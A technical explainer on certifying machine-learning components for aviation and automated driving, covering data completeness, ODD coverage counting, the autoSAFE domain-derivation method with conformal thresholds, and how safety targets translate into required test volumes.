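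Records of where the data came from help the team find errors that affect many images at once. EASA mentions causes such as taking data from a single source and using a different camera in development than in service. It also warns about errors that people introduce while cleaning the data. For example, someone who deletes dark images because they look like camera faults may remove most of the images taken at dusk.

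Labels need their own checks, and an applicant that pays another company to label its images must still set the quality requirements. Software can help reviewers find labels that may be wrong. In the research project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a tool called Cleanlab flagged 120 labelling errors and 722 near-duplicates among 60,000 handwritten digits, according to slides that EASA (2024) published. The tool relies on a trained model to identify likely errors. The model for the digits was 97 per cent accurate, but the one for photographs of aircraft damage reached only 75 per cent, so the errors flagged using that model are less reliable.

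MLEAP also supplied working definitions of two terms. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its key characteristics have a distribution similar to that in operation. To compare distributions, EASA suggests standard statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test uses the largest gap

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of images in which a parameter is at most x, and G(x) is the expected share. If the sun is below 15 degrees in 5 per cent of the images but on 20 per cent of real approaches, D is at least 0.15. Such a test normally looks at one parameter at a time. A dataset could pass it for brightness and again for visibility, yet contain no images that are both dark and hazy.

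Adding images of rare conditions makes a dataset less representative, as with low sun on the road. Suppose 1 per cent of approaches face a low sun, but the team raises this share to 20 per cent in its images. If the detector misses 6 per cent of runways in low sun and 0.5 per cent otherwise, its miss rate on these images is 1.6 per cent. The team can correct for the extra images by weighting each condition by its real share:

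0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 6% ≈ 0.56%.

This works only if the images in each group are typical of that group and the 1 per cent figure is right. The team should derive that figure from flight schedules and runway directions, and report the 6 per cent as well.

Teams can also add synthetic data by flipping, rotating or cropping existing images, or by generating new ones in a simulator. Simulated images can show conditions that would be dangerous to record. Altered copies are easier to make, but they show only the runway and day captured in the original photograph.

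### What MLEAP found about data

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out MLEAP for EASA from May 2022 to May 2024. They reviewed more than 80 methods of assessing the completeness and representativeness of data and selected about 20 for testing, first on small public datasets and then on aviation tasks. The project's three aviation tasks were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs, and compressing the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones.

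The collision-avoidance tables made a good check because they are complete by construction. One method, principal component analysis, reduces many measurements to two or three that people can plot, and complete data were expected to fill the plot evenly. The plot for these tables instead showed regular patterns and a strong imbalance, so an uneven plot is weak evidence that something is missing.

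The researchers also tested what altered copies add to the damage photographs. With the copies, the plot became denser but covered a smaller area. Activity inside the network followed the same trends as before, and EASA's slides conclude from this that the model does not learn from the copies. That may go too far, since developers want the network to treat a flipped dent like the original. But the copies probably added little variety. For speech, the team tried four ways of turning recordings into numbers. None captured meaning, so they could not show whether the recordings covered the instructions that controllers give.

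The most useful result may be the number of images for each type of damage. The damage dataset had 3,659 training images of dents and 28 of lightning strikes, and its test set had 522 and 3. The project's target was to detect more than 95 per cent of damage. A detector that finds only half of all lightning strikes would still find all three in the test set one time in eight.

The same count included 284 blurry images, 7.7 per cent of the dent training images. The slides describe the ODD as photographs taken under "acceptable lighting and blur conditions". Without a numerical limit on blur, nobody can say whether those 284 images belong in the dataset.

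*MLEAP*, the project's final report by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, concludes that no single method or tool was sufficient for measuring the completeness or representativeness of data. They found almost no tools made for this purpose, and the results of the methods they adapted needed expert analysis. They also point out that an objective measurement requires knowing the full extent and distribution of the phenomena in the real world, which is what the data are supposed to reveal. They advise using the ODD to set data requirements before collection and the trained model's behaviour to find weaknesses afterwards. They consider the available methods reasonably good for classification but much less so for tasks such as transcription.

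### Counting the combinations

A more direct way to assess completeness, which EASA also suggests, is to divide each parameter's range into bins and count how many data points fall into each combination, or cell. If parameter i has kᵢ bins, the number of cells is

N = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ.

Five parameters with ten bins each give 100,000 cells, and ten parameters give ten billion. A camera that takes ten images per second would need about 32 years to put one image in each of the ten billion cells, even if no two images fell in the same cell. Real recordings cluster heavily, because most flights take place in ordinary conditions.

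Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way of reducing the number of cells. Engineers first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, and use this to exclude combinations that are impossible or do not matter for safety. Finally, they divide what is left into bins, with smaller bins where safety depends more on the exact value, and calculate

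coverage = cells with at least one data point / all remaining cells.

The target is 100 per cent coverage, and the engineers turn any empty cells into new test scenarios. Statistics on which conditions usually occur together do not help much, because an unlikely cell still counts. Engineers could exclude unlikely cells only if the authority agrees.

The DLR researchers tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots on climbing or descending to avoid a collision. They had only five variables, so they skipped the merging step.

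| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to the closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine kinds | 9 | 1 |

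The full grid has 55,296,000 cells. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice reduces it to 192,000.

Two constraints then reduce the grid further. The first excludes altitude differences too large to close in the time left. The researchers count a vertical gap under 100 feet as a near collision, and one's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest difference that matters is

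h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 τ) feet.

With ten seconds left, for example, only differences of up to 633 feet remain in the grid. The second constraint excludes aircraft that are already moving apart vertically. Together, the constraints leave 76,416 cells, about 60 per cent fewer than before. By calculation, the first removes about a fifth of the cells and the second half of the rest.

Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. These covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36 per cent), with an average of about 300 rows per covered cell. The constraints removed more than two-thirds of the covered cells, leaving 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 cells covered (2.62 per cent). Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figures are no surprise, but they show that a large dataset can leave most of the domain uncovered. The most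 practical result is a list of the 74,415 cells still to fill, which is a manageable number for a simulator.

The headline reduction of 60 per cent excludes a much larger earlier one. Fixing two variables had already removed 99.7 per cent of the original cells by narrowing the range of encounters considered. The other aircraft always flies level in these simulations, so the data could cover at most 9 × 6,455 = 58,095 of the original cells, or about 0.1 per cent. If the real ODD includes other aircraft that climb or descend, even full coverage of the smaller grid would leave those encounters untested.

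The second constraint also removes safety-relevant cases, although Stefani and colleagues say that their reduction discards none. Suppose a pilot is 50 feet below another aircraft and descending at 200 feet per minute, five seconds before they pass. The constraint removes this case because the aircraft are moving apart vertically, yet they will pass with a vertical gap of only 67 feet, which is a near collision by the researchers' own threshold. Cells in which the right advice is to do nothing also need tests, because even when two aircraft are moving safely apart, the network could wrongly advise the pilot to reverse direction and so create a conflict.

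A team that fixes these problems and reaches 100 per cent has shown that its data include at least one point in every cell it kept. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the component gave the right answer there, and one point per cell is far too few to estimate an error rate. The choice of bins also affects how similar the situations within a cell are. In VerticalCAS, an altitude bin is 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, so two encounters in the same cell are physically similar. For a runway detector, a single photograph of one airport could fill the cell "dusk, haze, 2 km from the runway", even if the data included no other airport in those conditions.

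### Parameters that nobody listed

In the table format that DLR adapted from ISO 34503, leaving out a parameter means assuming that it does not affect the system. According to the preprint, the team must later confirm these assumptions. This is difficult because a parameter that nobody thought of does not appear on any list of assumptions to check.

The pilot's response time, for example, is in the ODD for pyCASX, with a value of zero, but is not among the five variables of the VerticalCAS study. A team could therefore fill all 76,416 cells without testing a late response. If the system tells a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the pilot reacts five seconds late, the aircraft will be 125 feet lower than planned, which is more than the 100 feet that separate a safe pass from a near collision.

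If the team added response time with ten bins, the grid would have 764,160 cells. All its existing data are for an instant reaction, so coverage would drop from 100 to 10 per cent even though neither the data nor the component had changed. Dropping a parameter from a full grid never lowers the coverage figure and often raises it. A team under pressure to reach a target therefore has an incentive to keep its parameter list short, so a reviewer should ask which parameters it considered and rejected.

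The preprint recommends that engineers look for missing parameters by following the signal from its source to the sensor. For a runway detector, they would follow the light from the runway through haze and rain, the lens cover and the lens to the camera chip, and ask at each point what could change the image. They would probably then think of water drops and scratches, which are easy to forget when considering only weather and airports.

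Test failures can also show that the bins are too wide or that a parameter is missing. If the detector finds the runway in one image and misses it in another from the same cell, the images must differ in something that the bins do not capture. If most of the missed runways have fresh black asphalt, for example, the team should add the runway surface to the ODD and count its cells again.

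## Deriving the intended domain from recorded data

Experts can usually state the range of one parameter, but describing how parameters depend on each other is much harder, especially when weather is involved. Recordings already contain these dependencies, because an aircraft can only record combinations of conditions that it has encountered. Christensen and colleagues therefore compute an operational design domain (ODD) from existing data with the open-source program autoSAFE. The program gives any combination of conditions a score between 0 and 1, called the affinity, and counts the combination as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold.

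### From records to a boundary

Each record is a list of numbers, one for each parameter. For a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, the parameters could be the altitude difference to the other aircraft, the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft, the time to the closest approach and the previous advice. People first label every record as inside or outside the intended domain. The program then randomly sets aside some of the records labelled inside for later use, and rescales the parameters to comparable ranges.

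It then merges duplicate inside records but leaves outside records unmerged. It divides the space of conditions into cells as wide as each sensor's recording resolution and keeps the inside record nearest to each cell's average. It records the number of merged records as evidence of coverage, but this number does not affect the boundary.

Each remaining inside record becomes an anchor with its own kernel, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls smoothly with distance:

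αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ · Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ² ).

Here x is the condition in question, xᵢ is the anchor, k runs over the parameters, and wᵢₖ is the width of the kernel along parameter k. The program calculates the widths from the spacing of the anchors. Apart from a tiny lower limit that keeps them above zero, they follow

wᵢₖ² ≈ D² · ln N · exp(−dᵢₖ / D),

where N is the number of anchors, D is the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and dᵢₖ is the distance to that neighbour along parameter k. With 1,000 anchors, an anchor whose neighbour is one median distance away gets a width of about 1.6 D. If the neighbour is five times as far away, the width is only about 0.2 D. An isolated recording therefore supports only the conditions very close to it.

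The program combines all the kernels into one affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

Suppose a condition lies 1.01 widths from one anchor and 1.18 widths from another. The two kernels give it affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, which combine to

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

This formula counts each duplicate as separate support, so duplicates have to be removed. If a recorder wrote the same state ten times and each copy gave a nearby condition an affinity of 0.3, the total would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, although only one state supports it. In a test on a ring-shaped domain, adding duplicates reduced the overlap with the duplicate-free result to 0.685 (1 would be a perfect match), and merging them raised it to 0.936.

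Finally, the program deals with the outside records, which should have low affinity. The team sets a cap, and the program finds the outside record with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every outside record is at or below the cap. Suppose the condition in the example is an outside record, the cap is 0.1, and each step halves the squared width of a kernel, which squares that kernel's affinity. The combined affinity then falls from 0.8 to 0.68, 0.52, 0.35, 0.18 and 0.08, where the program stops.

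Shrinking a kernel also removes support from legitimate conditions around its anchor. Christensen and colleagues measured this loss in 72 configurations with artificial data. The program met the cap in all of them, and after the shrinking it rejected at most 5 per cent of the inside test points it had previously accepted.

### Setting the threshold

The program calibrates the membership threshold on the inside records it set aside. The team chooses a false-exclusion budget ε, the share of legitimate conditions it can tolerate losing. The program calculates the affinity of each of the n held-out records, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the affinity at position

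k = ε · (n + 1), rounded down.

With 99 held-out records and a budget of 10 per cent, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity.

This works because a new record is equally likely to have any rank when its affinity is ranked with those of the 99 held-out records, provided that all 100 come from the same source and nothing distinguishes the new one. Its affinity falls below the tenth-lowest held-out affinity only if it is among the lowest ten of the 100, which has a probability of 10 per cent. This argument, called split conformal calibration, requires no assumption about the shape of the domain and is the best-founded part of the method.

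A smaller budget requires more records. A budget of 1 per cent requires at least 99, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the lowest affinity among them. A budget of one in a million would require at least 999,999.

The 10 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the team could have drawn, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, but the team draws only one. The share of new records that its threshold accepts follows a beta distribution, and *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) gives the formula. For 99 records and a 10 per cent budget, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), so the true exclusion rate has a 95 per cent chance of being between about 5 and 17 per cent. With 1,000 records, which both papers describe as sufficient for most purposes, the rate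 has about a 96 per cent chance of being between 8 and 12 per cent. The safety case should therefore state the size of the calibration set next to the budget.

In tests on artificial domains, Christensen and colleagues observed exclusion rates of 9.85 to 10.35 per cent for a 10 per cent budget. But they drew the records independently, as the argument assumes, whereas real records come in sequences. A held-out record chosen at random will often have a higher affinity because one of the anchors was recorded a second earlier on the same flight. Records from a new flight have no such neighbours, so the threshold would be too high and the system would exclude more than 10 per cent of them. A team could avoid this by holding out whole flights, but it would then need about as many held-out flights as it now needs held-out records.

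Also, the guarantee limits how often the program rejects a legitimate condition, but not how often it accepts one outside the intended domain.

### What people still decide

Christensen and colleagues qualify their phrase "fully automatic" in a footnote, which separates most of the method's quantities into the groups shown here.

| Quantity | Group | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inside and outside labels | Documented input | The team's data management |
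| Recording resolution of each parameter | Documented input | Specification of the recording system |
| False-exclusion budget | Documented input | Decision by the team |
| Affinity cap for outside records | Documented input | Decision by the team |
| Kernel widths | Calibrated from data | Spacing of the anchors |
| Membership threshold | Calibrated from data | Held-out records and the budget |
| Lower limit on widths, relative to the largest | Fixed constant | Design of the method |
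| Rule that widths grow with √(ln N) | Fixed constant | Design of the method |
| Factor by which kernels shrink | Fixed constant | Design of the method |

"Fully automatic" thus means that nobody intervenes between the inputs and the result, not that the data alone determine the ODD. Two teams with the same inputs and random seed get the same ODD, whatever the order of their records, so a reviewer can rerun the program and concentrate on the inputs.

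The cap is the hardest input to justify. Christensen and colleagues took the idea of different caps for different risks from the development assurance levels (DALs). The DALs do not supply values for the caps, because they grade the rigour of development, whereas affinity measures closeness to recorded conditions and is not a probability. A team could reasonably choose a lower cap at DAL B than at DAL D, but it would have to determine and justify both values itself.

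The threshold also makes the cap harder to interpret. In the collision-avoidance tests, the calibrated thresholds were about 0.99, so caps of 0.01 and 0.5 would both exclude every outside record. They would differ in how much of the space around those records the program also excludes. A sensible way to justify the chosen cap would therefore be to state how far from an outside record conditions could still be hazardous, and to show that the cap excludes everything within that distance.

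The footnote omits the ranges used for rescaling and the treatment of angles, which both belong on the list of documented inputs. The ranges determine which conditions count as close. If a team doubles the altitude range, a difference of 100 feet counts for half as much. In the horizontal collision-avoidance test, bearings of 179 and −179 degrees are both almost directly behind the aircraft, two degrees apart, but the kernels treat them as 358 degrees apart. Records on one side therefore give no support to conditions on the other.

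The fixed constants can also make the derived domain inaccurate. For an artificial domain with five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the standard width rule gave an overlap with the true domain of at most 0.029, while a narrower width raised it as high as 0.591. Calibrating the threshold corrects much of this error, but Christensen and colleagues leave a better rule for higher dimensions to future work.

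### The collision-avoidance tests

The main tests used states recorded in earlier experiments with two research systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. Merging duplicates left 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. For each system, Christensen and colleagues compared the computed ODD with a known one on a million test points. They drew half of these evenly from the known parameter ranges, widened by 10 per cent, and made the other half by slightly shifting randomly chosen anchors.

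Precision is the share of accepted points that lie in the known ODD. Recall is the share of points in the known ODD that the program accepts.

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of test points inside the known ODD | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Threshold for a 10 per cent budget | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Precision | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold tested | 0.633 | 0.655 |
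| Recall at the calibrated threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |

The high precision is weak evidence because both known ODDs set only a minimum and maximum for each parameter and forbid no combinations within those ranges. If all the recordings lie within the ranges, a method can lose precision only by including values outside them. A program that used the smallest and largest recorded value of each parameter as its limits would therefore score a precision of 1.

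The known ODDs also cover only part of the conditions for which the original research systems were built. For the vertical system, they cover only encounters in which the altitude difference is at most 3,000 feet, the closest approach is at most 40 seconds away, and the other aircraft flies level.

In a more informative test, Christensen and colleagues cut a hole in the vertical domain by declaring all states within 300 feet of the other aircraft's altitude and within 8 seconds of the closest approach to be outside it. This produced 62,192 outside records. They picked 20,000 anchors at random from the remaining records and set the cap at 0.01. The program needed 4,389 steps, in which it shrank 235 kernels.

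In a test on new points from the hole, a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the anchors, wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of them. autoSAFE wrongly accepted 4.2 per cent without using the outside records and 0.55 per cent with them. Most of its advantage over the hull therefore comes from following the data closely, and the outside records remove most of the remaining errors.

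Excluding this hole from a real domain would be odd, since a collision-avoidance system is needed most when two aircraft are about to meet. The test still fairly checks whether the program can leave a hole in the domain. But the program had 62,192 examples of what to exclude, and a team excluding a real hazard may have only a dozen. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe regions may remain in the ODD if no records mark them as outside it.

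The hull is also a weak baseline. On all five artificial domains, the Gaussian mixture model, a standard statistical method, ranked test points slightly better than autoSAFE. Christensen and colleagues argue for autoSAFE because its result is repeatable, it limits the affinity of outside records, and the shrinking provably always ends. They do not claim better accuracy. Some simpler methods, such as measuring the distance to the nearest anchors, are just as independent of the order of the records, so the treatment of outside records is probably the strongest reason to prefer autoSAFE.

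### What low recall costs an operator

At the calibrated threshold, the program rejects about 41 per cent of the test points in the known vertical domain and 54 per cent of those in the horizontal one. These rates overstate how much flying time an operator would lose the system for, because half of the test points are spread evenly over the whole box, including combinations that aircraft rarely or never meet. For flights that resemble the recordings, the expected loss is 10 per cent of flying time, as the team budgeted.

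Excluding even 10 per cent of records is a lot for a collision-avoidance system. A 40-second encounter with one record per second produces 40 records. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of falling outside the ODD, only about one encounter in 70 would pass without an interruption (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). Real exclusions would cluster, so the share of uninterrupted encounters would be much higher, but a limit set per encounter would still suit the operator better than one set per record.

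The excluded conditions are also the unusual ones, in which pilots may most need advice. If the system gives no advice in a rare but legitimate encounter, the low recall itself creates a safety problem. If it only shows a warning, pilots who see that warning often will learn to ignore it.

The two systems need different remedies. For the vertical system, recall is only 0.633 even at the lowest threshold, so a more generous budget for accepting conditions would gain little. More recordings of the same kind would not help either, because a random selection of 5,000 anchors reached the same recall at that threshold as all 622,110. The operator needs recordings of conditions that the existing data does not cover. For the horizontal system, calibration alone reduces recall from 0.655 to 0.461. A smaller false-exclusion budget would recover some of that loss, but it would also mean accepting conditions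 further from the recordings.

### Frequent conditions and safe conditions

The main objection to the method is that it identifies where aircraft have flown, not where the component is safe. Suppose crews land towards a low sun every evening at one airport, and a runway detector often misses the runway there. The recordings contain thousands of distinct approaches like this, so the condition is well inside the computed ODD. A steep approach to a quiet airfield may be safe for the detector but lie outside the ODD because nobody recorded one.

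If someone labels a dangerous state as inside the ODD, that state and a small neighbourhood around it stay inside, even if it was recorded only once. This is because the affinity at an anchor is always 1, however small the kernel. Keeping hazards out of the ODD therefore depends entirely on the labels.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the computed ODD reflects where the data are dense, that safety within it needs separate work such as that in ISO 21448, and that the method supports expert-written ODDs without replacing them. They present the computed ODD as one artefact in a wider safety case, "not as certification-level safety evidence on its own". They have not tested the effect of wrong labels or of changes between development and service.

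The reply is sound but limited, because safety then depends mostly on the labels and the rest of the safety case. The package's description on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software, is less careful. It describes *autoSAFE* as deriving ODDs "purely from data" and says this can be done "to ensure safe operations". The sample code on the page uses a hand-picked threshold of 0.8 and has no calibration step, so an applicant who followed the page instead of the paper would leave out the best-founded part of the method.

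The proof by Christensen and colleagues does not guarantee that a region computed from recorded flights will approach the true domain. It shows that the computed region approaches the true one in volume as the number of anchors grows, but it assumes that the anchors are spread evenly over the true domain. Real flights cluster in ordinary conditions, and recording more of them will not supply data from conditions that crews avoid.

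Recorded data can include many conditions outside the intended domain, as a study of runway detection shows. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish the intended domain, the distribution of the training data, and the inputs on which a model gives the right answer. They checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images against an intended domain that limits the aircraft's distance, approach path and attitude. Only 7,868 images, about 64 per cent, were inside it. A program that was given all the images labelled as inside the domain would compute a domain that includes the other 4,344. Dario and colleagues removed those images before training.

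They also stress that a model can fail on images that closely resemble its training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that very good results from a detector of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, because the detector's task is not to find the model's mistakes. The same applies to affinity, which measures familiarity.

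One alternative is to build the domain from conditions in which the function worked. *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features* (Salvi, Weiß and Trapp, 2024) does this for a lane-change assistant. The method automatically evaluates the assistant's behaviour to find the conditions in which it meets its requirements, and produces rules that people can read and update after release. In the paper's case study, this let the assistant operate in a broader domain.

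This comes closer to answering the objection, but it needs a reliable judgement of whether the function behaved correctly in each condition. It also makes the domain depend on the component. If a team removes every condition in which its detector fails, the detector will do well in the remaining conditions, even if they are too few to be useful. Somebody still has to compare the resulting domain with the conditions the operator needs.

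### Earlier work on data and domains

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai and his co-authors, also uses data, but it starts with an ODD that engineers have specified and sorts data points by their relation to it. It does not compute a boundary, which Christensen and colleagues consider a gap. They add a repeatable way to calculate one and a formal way to compare two ODDs.

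The older approach is better at exposing errors in the specification. Its main example is a component for use during take-off, specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed at take-off, so either the component is not meant for them or the specification is wrong, and engineers have to find out which. If someone labelled the cargo flights as inside the ODD, autoSAFE would extend the computed ODD to cover them without anyone having to decide whether that was intended.

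The same example includes a data-processing error in which an altitude of 20,000 feet becomes 2,000. The false record looks like an ordinary take-off. autoSAFE would make it an anchor, and if no genuine records were nearby, the domain would include a small region that no aircraft had visited.

Neither approach can recover a parameter that nobody recorded. Kaakai and his co-authors describe a take-off domain defined by altitude and speed alone, in which warm air makes a seemingly normal point invalid. If the recordings contain no temperature, autoSAFE cannot distinguish the warm and cold cases either. If they do contain temperature, autoSAFE can learn which temperatures occurred at which altitudes, a dependency that an expert might well have left out.

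### Which EASA objectives the method supports

In an appendix, Christensen and colleagues list eleven objectives from EASA's concept paper that they say autoSAFE could contribute to, with the objectives' new numbers in the proposed Issue 03. They do not claim compliance with these objectives.

| Objectives | Subject | Contribution that the appendix describes |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Parameters of the ODD | An explicit boundary that includes dependencies between parameters |
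| DA-04, DM-07, DM-08 | Data quality and suitability of the ODD | Low affinity reveals gaps; anyone can repeat the calculation |
| DA-07 | Validation of requirements | Differences between an expert's ODD and the computed one |
| LM-07, LM-11 | Reproducible training and stable learning | The calculation of the ODD involves no random training |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Helps select test cases near the boundary and in thinly covered areas |
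| SA-02, SA-03 | Preparation for safety assessment in service | A measure to record, with a threshold |
| EXP-19 | Information for users about unsafe conditions | A signal that could trigger a warning |

The contribution to DA-07 is the most convincing because it uses two independent sources, the experts and the recordings. If the experts include a condition that is missing from the recordings, the team needs more data or a narrower ODD. The low recall of the vertical system is an example, because more than a third of the test points in the known domain have no recorded state near them. The experts may also have misunderstood how crews fly, if the recordings contain a condition they excluded.

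The team should use precision and recall for this comparison, not the paper's formal definition of similarity, which the appendix also cites. That definition treats two ODDs as similar if they lead to the same set of outputs. The vertical system has only nine possible outputs, so a domain that ends at an altitude difference of 1,000 feet would count as similar to one that ends at 3,000 feet, provided both can produce all nine. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the definition doesn't account for how often each output occurs or how much it matters for safety.

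Checking training data against an operational design domain (ODD) can become circular if the ODD was computed from the same data, because the data will almost always cover it. The ODD for this check therefore has to come from other recordings or from experts.

A repeatable calculation of the ODD provides almost no support for LM-07 and LM-11, where EASA asks about the component's training. It does not make a runway detector's training more stable. According to the appendix, its evidence concerns only the construction of the ODD.

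EXP-19 calls for information about unsafe conditions, but according to the appendix, affinity cannot show whether a condition is unsafe. A warning based on affinity should therefore tell pilots that the situation is unlike the recordings, and their training should make clear that the advice can be wrong even without a warning.

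## From a safety target to performance evidence

A detector can fail often even in a condition that closely resembles its recordings. To show that it is safe within its operational design domain (ODD), engineers must know how often it fails there and how often it is allowed to fail. They derive the permitted rate from the rate of harm that people will tolerate from the whole vehicle or aircraft. This takes several assumptions, and a wrong one can change the amount of testing required a hundredfold.

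### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of test kilometres without a dangerous event. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard permits criteria without numbers but strongly favours numerical ones. A manufacturer can require the function to be at least as safe as an existing system, to prevent more harm than it causes, to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, or to add little to the death rate of the healthiest age group. The figures come mostly from records of fatal accidents and studies of ordinary driving, according to *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022).

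An annex to the standard works through an emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out its steps. The benchmark is human driving: unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that people cause. Take one such collision per 2 million kilometres as an illustration. If unintended braking happens at random with a constant rate A per kilometre, a car covers a distance τ without it with probability e^(−Aτ). Engineers choose τ so that a system exactly at the limit has only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

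e^(−Aτ) = 0.05, so τ = −ln(0.05) / A ≈ 3 / A.

The test is therefore 6 million kilometres long. The car fails if it brakes for no reason even once. The team may not then extend the test, because every extension gives an unsafe system another chance to pass. A team that expects an occasional event can design the test from the start to allow one, but must then drive about 4.7 / A kilometres.

Because most unintended braking hurts nobody, the annex lets engineers divide the limit by the probability that braking leads to harm. If another car is close behind in one case out of ten and its driver fails to stop in half of those cases, one in 20 unintended brakings ends in a collision. One unintended braking is then allowed per 100,000 kilometres, and the test distance falls to 300,000 kilometres.

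Putze and colleagues object that the annex treats such probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the system. If the function operates only in traffic jams, there is nearly always a car close behind, and "one in ten" is badly wrong. They also note that several kinds of behaviour can cause the same harm, but the annex does not add them up. Braking too hard for a real obstacle can also cause a rear-end collision, so both kinds of braking have to share one limit.

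### From the vehicle to the detector

The same reasoning leads from a vehicle to a learned component. Put the pedestrian detector in a driverless shuttle, where no driver can make up for a miss. The numbers are illustrative. The manufacturer tolerates 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, each of them a failure to brake for a pedestrian in the shuttle's path. The shuttle meets such a pedestrian 0.01 times per hour, or once in 100 hours, so it may fail in

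10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

of these encounters, or one in 100,000. A radar also covers the road, and the shuttle fails to brake only if both sensors miss the pedestrian. If the radar fails in 1 of 100 detector misses, the detector's own limit relaxes to

10⁻⁵ / 0.01 = 10⁻³.

If a detector misses with probability p, the probability that it has no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which again gives n ≈ 3 / p.

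| The radar also fails in | Detector may miss | Encounters needed, with no miss | Ordinary driving to meet them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every detector miss (same as no radar) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 million hours |
| 1 of 10 detector misses | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million hours |
| 1 of 100 detector misses | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 hours |

A detector that only just meets its limit has a 95 per cent chance of failing this test. One that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the last row allows, still has about a 26 per cent chance of failing a test of 3,000 encounters. The team needs a detector that misses far fewer pedestrians than the limit allows, or a longer test that tolerates a few misses.

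The encounter rate is also an input. If the route passes a school and pedestrians step out ten times as often, the detector's limit becomes ten times stricter. If the team estimates the encounter rate from recordings, that estimate is uncertain too. Betschinske and colleagues explain that combining two estimates, each with 95 per cent confidence, guarantees only 90 per cent confidence in the result.

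The example also allots the whole 10⁻⁷ to missed pedestrians. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) allots only a tenth to a half of the acceptable risk to perception errors, because other failures can also kill. The paper also calculates that, without redundancy, a company would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show by direct testing that automated driving is at least ten times safer than human driving. Labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

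Some perception errors do no harm because another component corrects them or because nobody is in the way. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) accounts for this using recordings from German motorways. It still finds that a vehicle needs a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ to fail only once in a million hours.

### What the second sensor is worth

The radar reduces the test from 300,000 encounters to 3,000, provided that it fails in only 1 of 100 detector misses. To confirm that figure directly with 95 per cent confidence, the team would need about 300 detector misses in which the radar never failed. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would take about 300,000 encounters to produce that many misses, so the test would be as large as the original. The team can keep the smaller test only by testing the radar separately and assuming that its failures are independent of the detector's. This assumption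 is a documented assurance input, and probably the most important one in the calculation.

The assumption that the sensors miss independently can fail even when neither sensor affects the other. For example, a detector and a radar might each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in dry weather and 1 in 10 in heavy rain, with misses independent within each kind of weather. If heavy rain accounts for 1 per cent of encounters, each sensor misses about 1 pedestrian in 500 overall. An engineer who knew only this average and assumed independence would expect the radar to miss 1 in 500 of the pedestrians the detector misses. It would actually miss about 1 in 20, because about half of the detector's misses happen in heavy rain, when the radar misses 1 in 10.

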